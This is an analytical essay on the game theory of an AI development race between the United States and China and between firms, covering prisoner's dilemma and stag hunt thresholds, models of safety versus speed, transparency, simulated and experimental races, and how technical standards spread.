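Below this threshold, each country would build even if it were sure the other had stopped, but above it, each would rather pause as long as the other does. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out and the expected payoff is −qD. A country that pauses while its rival builds can expect −(1 − q)W − qD, which is worse. If one country builds, the other therefore does better to build too, whether q is above or below the threshold.

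With D nine times W, the threshold is 10%. The table sets W = 1 and D = 9.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Both pause | Build while rival pauses | Both build | Pause while rival builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | Borderline |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |

Ash thought that deterrence could not work unless the risk of doom was "well north of 50%". The threshold is above 50% only if W is larger than D, so his figure implies that the gain from winning is greater than the harm from losing control. Few governments are likely to think that taking over the world is worth an even chance of human extinction, though some people might. A commenter on the essay pointed out that winning could mean directing the resources of the whole reachable universe, and that reaching superintelligence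 quickly might let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a country whose rival has paused isn't going to lose. Fear of losing, which drives most arguments for racing, matters when a country doubts that its rival has really stopped. With the payoffs above, pausing is the better choice only if the probability that the rival pauses is greater than (1 − q)W/(qD). That probability must exceed 44% if the risk of losing control is 20%, and 81% if the risk is 12%, which is just above the threshold.

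If losing to the rival is three times as bad as winning is good, the trust required at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%. If losing to the rival is as bad as losing control, it rises to 80%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning about this attitude from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They could race even in a stag hunt, and if two governments both raced, each would be making its best response to the other.

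The essay also assumes that q is the same whether one country builds or both do. Aschenbrenner disagrees, because he thinks a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety. Suppose a lone builder has a 5% chance of losing control, and a race raises that chance to 20%. With the same W and D, building alone is worth 0.50, mutual pausing 0, pausing while the rival builds −1.40, and mutual racing −1.80. Each country then does better by building if its rival pauses and by pausing if its rival builds. This is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to convince the other that it will build no matter what. If racing itself causes much of the danger, then neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt describes the race well.

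### When one country is ahead

The essay treats the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Its model has four variables: the capability gap between the front-runner and the laggard, the winner's advantage W, the cost C of an uncontrolled AI, and technological uncertainty σ. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.

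Each country either races or pauses. A country that pauses develops AI with maximum safety and can still win, so the "moratorium" in this model is closer to a long delay than a permanent ban. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at several surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

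Racing against a rival that pauses is worthwhile when C is below

[W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1−s)/σ)) × L − 1.

Here s is the chance that racing stays safe, which is 0.85, and L is the chance that the country would lose if both went at the same pace. A second formula gives the cost at which a country would pause even against a rival that races. Depending on where C falls, there are four situations:

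| Situation | Front-runner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the front-runner does |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Safe harmony | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Pauses whatever the front-runner does |

If two countries are exactly level in a winner-takes-all race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Both race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in the trust situation, which is a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same progression in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate risk, and only pacing is an equilibrium at high risk.

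More uncertainty makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. If σ is 0.2, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68%, and C needs to be only about 0.8 for the pause to hold. A smaller prize has a similar effect. σ measures how much luck determines who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

If the 15% figure were 5%, the cost needed for a mutual pause between equals would rise from about 1.6 to 2.9, even though racing would then give a smaller boost to speed.

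Symmetrical models can't represent subversion, where the front-runner pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both went at the same pace. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner does best to pause even though the laggard races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and avoids the risk of causing a catastrophe itself. The laggard races because that is its best chance of catching up. On these numbers, a leading country that follows the warning never to slow down alone would be acting against its own interests. But its restraint doesn't remove the danger from the laggard, so an agreement would have to give the laggard a reason to accept being second.

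### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. If so, rivals would see a country close to building it as a threat to their survival and might attack first. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would be disastrous for the country that built it. The few people who controlled such a system could also take over their own country, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

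They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) ranks the four outcomes the same way.

But a race is worse than mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma too, so showing this doesn't establish that the AI race is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint must also be better than racing alone. The three dangers make racing alone less attractive, because a lone builder could also be attacked, lose control or suffer a coup. Whether they make it worse than mutual restraint depends on how likely they are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of losing control.

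They do argue that the prize and the danger grow together. A decisive advantage would require AI to improve too fast for anyone to catch up, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Doubling the value of winning while D stays at 9 raises the essay's threshold from 10% to 18%. Their conclusion then holds only if the faster progress raises the risk above 18%. It might well do so, but they don't show that it would.

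Their illustrative payoffs make cooperation look easy. If the second player's number is read first, as their argument requires, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They use this wide margin to argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

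Another example in the same paper gives a very different answer. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It will build, because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test setting the atmosphere alight.

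### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

All these models need a value for winning, and there is no agreement on what that value is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats whether a decisive advantage is technically possible as deeply uncertain, but points out that foreign governments may come to fear one anyway as AI improves.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the jump in military power would have to be very fast, because rivals could match a gradual one, and that it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect advanced AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to make an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it brings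 a lasting advantage.

A smaller advantage from winning weakens the case for racing. In the RAND example, raising the second country's payoff B from 2 to 8 cuts the temptation from 2 to 0.5, so a cost of 1 is now enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An agreement should therefore be less likely to break down if governments doubt that winning would be decisive. But a false belief in a decisive advantage would produce the same race as a true one, because governments act on what they believe.

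Abraham and colleagues also mention that the second country might do better than the first, for instance by copying its work at lower cost. And faster development might cause small accidents that turn the public against AI and slow the country down. In either case, the reward for speed could disappear even without a treaty.

### What governments and publics believe

Surveys show that many people take the risk seriously. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. Roussel and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from 2023 in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction. The two YouGov polls used different questions, so their results aren't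 directly comparable.

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that the risk is not zero. If D is nine times W, the game changes at exactly 10%. Many of the people closest to the technology therefore have estimates near the threshold, and modest disagreements about how bad a catastrophe would be are enough to put them on different sides of it.

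The two governments' views matter most, but there is less evidence about them. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments became more worried between 2023 and 2025, citing Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the new government safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues write that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals, and they quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he means it, he sees the prize as very large and the risk as small, and with those payoffs the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

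American policy has not always matched the rhetoric of a race. Rendall and colleagues note that the government loosened its export controls enough for Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and little of the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. This kind of evidence would not reveal a secret programme, so it is unlikely to reassure an American official who already suspects one. China could also start racing because it believes the American story of a race.

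### When the two governments disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If the United States instead puts the risk of losing control at 5% and China puts it at 20%, with D still nine times W, the United States expects to do better by building whatever China does. China would pause if the United States did, but it can see that the United States won't. It then expects −1.80 if it builds and −2.60 if it pauses, so it builds too. Swapping the two estimates gives the same result. A mutual pause requires both governments' risk estimates to be above the threshold, so one government with a low estimate is enough to start a race.

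Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone. Katzke and Futerman hope that two governments could come to trust each other simply by showing that they are rational. But a rational leader who thinks the risk is small will race even with perfect proof that the other side has stopped. Evidence about the risk, penalties, or the prospect of retaliation might change that leader's mind.

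If both governments think the risk is high, inspections are more likely to work, because each wants to pause and only needs to know that the other has paused. The essay concludes that a treaty would then, strictly speaking, need no enforcement. Both governments would still have to start pausing at about the same time, because neither has a reason to stop alone once they are racing.

A pause could also become harder to maintain as it made AI safer. If safety research during the pause cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the stag hunt in the table would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would be tempted to break the pause. The resulting race would be less dangerous than the one they had avoided, with an expected loss of 0.45 each instead of 1.80, but both would still be worse off than if they had kept the pause. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar if countries could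 change course over time, with pausing rational until a little more safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

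## How rivalry sets the speed and safety of development

The games so far gave each side two options, to race or to pause. A real developer can also go a little faster or test a little less. Models that let speed and safety vary by degree show how much rivalry reduces safety, and how that reduction depends on the number of rivals, how hostile they are and what they know about each other.

### Racing to the Precipice

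Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the attitude of "Better dead than Red". Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

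The range of skill between teams, μ, measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all safety precautions gains a team one point. If skill varies by only half a point between teams, a reckless team can beat any careful one, but if it varies by ten points, recklessness rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which loses it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

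s = μ/(en).

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and a skill range of μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. More teams or more enmity lower safety, and a wider range of skill raises it. Once μ reaches e times the number of teams, every team takes full precautions.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weak teams cut the most corners. If everyone knows everything, the leading team looks only at its lead over the second team, Δ, and sets its safety at Δ/e (or at 1, if Δ is larger than e). At that level the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

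| Enmity | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in most of these cases. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous AI results only if the winner is weak, which means both teams must be weak. When they also know each other's capability, being closely matched is enough. A wider range of skill makes both situations less likely, but the chance of two weak teams falls faster than the chance of two closely matched ones. In the last row, however, where enmity is lower and the range of skill is narrow, full information is safer than partial information.

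In the column with the lowest risk, teams don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would achieve it. Today's leading developers can compare their models on the same tests, so the other two columns are a better guide, and the choice between those two depends on the numbers.

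### The number of competitors

With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% when every team knows every team's capability. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because they make a weak and reckless winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, for example, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

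Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), also suggests that fewer competitors would be safer. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

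Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another.

Merging teams may not help when the rivals are countries. If the United States combined its laboratories into one national project, fewer teams would compete, but China might see the project as a military programme and become more hostile. In the formula s = μ/(en), halving the number of teams leaves s unchanged if it also doubles the enmity.

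### How much luck decides the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, which is hard to believe of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the set-up, make the players two states, and add luck. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of half a point wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. Decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving on something they already understand.

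A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a state that cuts corners can be more confident of gaining from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then greatly increased spending, and it later went ahead with the first test despite a lingering fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

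Luck also affects whether openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, and then both can take more care. Or they may find that they are nearly level, and neglect safety to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that. As m falls, states that know they are level quickly become more careful, because a small lead no longer decides who wins.

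Openness may also do little damage in that example. If the higher score always wins, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* apply again, and with these values they put the risk at just under 50% with or without knowledge of the rival. The danger of information is a serious concern only when the race is highly decisive and the range of skill is wide.

Emery-Xu and colleagues match four historical cases to the model:

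| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile case is the most instructive of the four. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. A credible count might have prevented the rush. But four chosen cases can't test a model, and some have other explanations. For example, countries that stayed out of the nuclear race under the treaty also received civilian technology in return and feared retaliation if they joined the race.

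Two extensions of the basic model matter for AI. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI laboratory about to lose still has powerful systems of its own. In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own safety work but gets only part of the benefit, so both do less. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, safety is 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, unless precautions were already at their maximum. The other extension lets states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. Even a state that cares a great deal takes fewer precautions when its rival is reckless than when its rival is careful.

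A close race isn't always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that decide whether to use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile states and raises it between very hostile ones. A desperate laggard may risk using the unsafe technology if it is very hostile to the leader, but would give up if it were less hostile.

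### Choosing speed from moment to moment

Players in all the models above except the last choose once and then wait for the result. AI developers choose again every few months and can see at least some of what their rivals are doing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard when both men want it.

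*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, gives a fuller answer with a model in which two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can occur while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it passes that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed g, the same rate as safety.

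A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at rate β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at rate k = α − β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r, which is higher than k.

Take two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the safety boundary, and suppose that the danger beyond it is a constant hazard h. If both race for ever, each firm's future is worth

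1/(r − k + h)

times its current profit. If both pace for ever, there is no hazard but growth is slower, and the future is worth

1/(r − gk).

With r = 0.3, k = 0.2 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth 6.7 if h is 0.05 and 3.3 if h is 0.2. Racing and pacing are worth the same when h = (1 − g)k, which is 0.1 with these numbers.

This comparison shows when pacing becomes possible. If racing is worth more, either firm can race and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever the other does, so no promise to pace will last. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when pacing is worth more. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows down alone from speed 1 to speed g, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth but escapes the hazard h for as long as it stays in front, so it will slow down only if h is above (1 − g)α. If both firms slow down together, each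 also suffers less from the other's growth, so each loses only (1 − g)(α − β).

That leaves three regions. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, which fit the k used above, the cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25:

| Hazard (h) | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | Both |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would gain by pacing but could still be stuck racing, as in the stag hunt. The middle region has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

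The two strategies in the table depend only on the current situation. If firms can also react to past moves, other outcomes are possible, and some are worse for everyone else. When a firm's own growth rate α exceeds r + h, the two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing safely. Firms left to make their own agreement might therefore not choose the safest one.

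### What each part of the model does

Faster safety work favours pacing, because a firm that stays behind the safety line then gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.2 moves from the middle region to the one where pacing is the only equilibrium. Spending on safety research therefore encourages restraint as well as making AI safer. This effect is limited when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance past the safety line. Racing firms then draw ahead of safety so slowly that racing can remain an equilibrium even as g approaches 1.

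A higher α, meaning more profit from a firm's own progress, raises both cutoffs and favours racing. A higher β, meaning rivals hurt each other more, lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. This makes an existing joint slowdown easier to sustain, but firms already racing are no more likely to stop.

Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard grows with distance past the safety line, patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race.

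The firms' choice also depends on where they start. If the leading capability is already past the safety line, pacing means stopping until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, the firms will wait if safety needs less than about 1.6 years to catch up (taking all the rates as yearly). If it needs longer, they do better to race. Firms that would have paced from the start may therefore race if they leave it too late, even though the hazard and the profits are the same.

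In this model more danger always favours restraint, but that result depends on what a pause achieves. *Racing to Ruin* includes a variation in which existing danger persists even after every firm has stopped. A firm then considers only the extra danger the next step would add. If the background danger is severe but constant, the firm has no reason to stop, and a higher background level prolongs the race because firms have less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A government that believed a catastrophe was likely whatever it did could reason the same way.

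In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe doesn't affect a player's decision about when to move. This makes sense if somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, because the player would then suffer the catastrophe whether it came first or second. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger does affect the decision, because two firms that stay behind the safety line avoid it altogether. Much of the disagreement is therefore over whether stopping everyone is a real possibility, and a player who assumes that it isn't will ignore the one danger that might have persuaded it to stop.

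The least realistic assumption is probably the fixed rate of safety progress. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing slows safety work, because researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability and competition pulls both people and AI labour towards making systems more powerful. If so, a race is more dangerous than the model implies, and the case for pacing is stronger. But the assumption could also be wrong in the opposite direction. If safety researchers need to study more capable systems to make progress, pacing would slow safety work too, and the line would move away more slowly than the waiting firms expected.

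Both firms also know exactly where the line is. In practice they would need tests to find out, and two honest firms could disagree about whether they had crossed it.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that knowing more about a rival often increases the danger, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. These results are compatible because information about rivals plays a different role in each paper.

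In a one-shot race, a team learns how strong its rival is and then makes its only choice. If the rival is close behind, the team has a reason to cut corners, and it has no later move with which to reward or punish the rival. In a repeated race, a team also learns what its rival is doing and can respond if the rival speeds up. The rival keeps to a safe speed because it expects that response.

Fudenberg and Koh show this by adding a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, which is when the rival first sees it. During the delay, a firm can race in secret. After a delay of L it has built up a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing. The rates used above allow pacing to survive a delay of up to about 4.6 years if the hazard is 0.2. If the hazard is 0.12, just above the first cutoff, the longest delay is about eight months. When the case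 for pacing is weak, it takes much less secrecy to break it. (How to shorten the delay, and what that costs, belongs to the later discussion of verification.)

These figures rest on the generous assumption that an internal model is neither profitable nor dangerous until its developer deploys it. The danger would come earlier if people could lose control of a system inside a laboratory, and the gain from cheating would come earlier if an AI sped up its developer's own research.

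*Racing to Ruin* shows that faster detection can undermine an agreement to stop if it is still too slow. In the paper's model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. In one example, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival would be willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, two willing firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes one unit, they can't, because each would rather keep racing briefly to see whether the other has really stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will see it and follow quickly.

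This happens only when trust is low. If two firms are each sure that the other is rational, and each sees immediately when the other stops, neither ever goes past a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. The example is still a reason to doubt that every improvement in monitoring is progress.

In practice, governments would find it hard to share evidence about their conduct while keeping their exact capabilities secret. An inspector could confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed limit without disclosing how good the model was, but the confirmation would still give rivals some information about the developer's progress. In the one-shot game models, this side effect appears most dangerous when the rivals turn out to be almost level and a small lead would decide the race.

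### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states, but neither model fits the two governments perfectly.

Some differences make pacing easier for states than for firms. A firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cares about a disaster only because it would end the firm's profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' deaths would accept less risk, and Fudenberg and Koh agree that this would favour pacing.

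Another difference, which is harder to judge, is that the model's firms both profit when they advance together, since α is greater than β, while two governments that care mainly about relative power may see no gain in that. If α and β are equal, the first cutoff is zero, so pacing is possible at any level of danger, but the second cutoff, at which racing ends, does not change. Governments competing purely for power would therefore always have something to gain from a joint slowdown, but could still fail to get one even when the danger would seem intolerable to an outsider.

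The biggest obstacle to applying *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to governments is that its race never ends. A firm that falls behind keeps earning profits and can always respond later. A decisive advantage would end the race, as winning does in the earlier models, and the threat of a later response could then no longer sustain pacing. The model is a fair guide to two governments that expect the advantage to come gradually. If they expect it to come suddenly, the one-shot models fit better, as does the prisoner's dilemma whenever the risk of losing control is below the threshold set out earlier.

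Each government also has several AI companies under its jurisdiction, each with its own reasons to hurry. An agreement between governments slows the race only if each government can make its own companies comply.

### People in simulated races

In the models, players calculate correctly. Evidence from people is more limited, and some of it comes from role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the exercise *Intelligence Rising*, held from September 2020 to July 2024. Players act as governments and technology companies trying to build transformative AI.

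In the games, races between companies usually developed. Players who ran companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it inside the company. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, and deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. Players tended to form blocs along national lines, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, a possibility that single-winner models leave out.

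These findings are based on the recollections of three senior facilitators, not on measurements. The exercise is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so its design may encourage the dramatic outcomes that the facilitators remember. It is better evidence of what tempts players than of how often governments would give in to those temptations.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a more controlled test, a laboratory experiment from July 2026 in which 338 people raced in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rules. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moves them 1.5 steps and also pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20%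 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. But a winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. They found no significant sign of either. Further analysis showed that players responded to each other. In the full model, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant in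 one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe get 59 each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99. A player who is unsafe in every round gets about 12. The best plan is to get just ahead and then play safe, so players who watched their position closely may have been calculating well rather than panicking.

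The setback in this experiment hits only the winner, while the disaster in the other models hits everyone. A race in which each player could ruin both might produce more caution, or less, since a player who held back could still lose everything to a reckless rival. Copying a rival's last move does fit the argument of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the threat of answering unsafe choices with unsafe ones makes pacing possible, provided that the first moves are safe. In the experiment, players who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later.

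## How technical standards spread between countries

Countries have nothing to gain by cheating on many technical standards, whereas an agreement to slow AI development tempts them to cheat. If a company built phones to its own specification, they could not call anyone else's. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) calls standards of this kind network standards. Countries may need an institution to help them agree on a network standard, but not to enforce it, because a country that departs from the standard harms itself.

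International standards were uncommon until the 1980s. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Buthe, 2003) describes how companies and national bodies set most standards before then, with little regard for what other countries did. The few international standards covered widely used products such as freight containers and credit cards, whose standard thickness is 0.76 mm.

### Two countries, two standards

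Suppose the United States and China each have a format for reporting AI incidents. Each wants the other to adopt its format, because its own companies already use it, but reports in different formats are useless to both.

| | China uses the US format | China uses the Chinese format |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses the US format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| United States uses the Chinese format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

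As in the earlier coordination game, neither country gains by leaving a shared format, so the difficulty is in getting there. If the two can't communicate, and neither has a reason to expect the other to give way, the natural prediction is the equilibrium in which both randomise. Let q be the probability that China uses the US format. The United States is willing to randomise only if its two choices are worth the same, which means

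3q = 2(1 − q), so q = 2/5.

China therefore gives way with probability 2/5 and insists on its own format with probability 3/5. The same calculation for China shows that the United States does the same. They match on the US format with probability 3/5 × 2/5, or 6/25, and on the Chinese format with the same probability, so they match with probability 12/25. Otherwise, they fail to match, either because both insist (probability 9/25) or because both give way (4/25).

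Each country gets 1.2 on average. That is less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's format, and less than half of the 2.5 it could expect if they tossed a coin and both kept to the result. A committee that negotiates a standard does the same job as the coin toss, but more slowly. The business lobby is keen on such committees for this reason. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) warns that national AI laws and even standards are already diverging.

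### Power decides which standard wins

The table doesn't determine whose format the two countries will use. The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied this problem in radio, television, satellites and telephones. He concluded that countries usually saw what they could gain together but disagreed about which of several efficient outcomes to choose, and that relative power explained the result. Economists call these efficient outcomes the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Both outcomes in the table where the countries agree on a format are on it.

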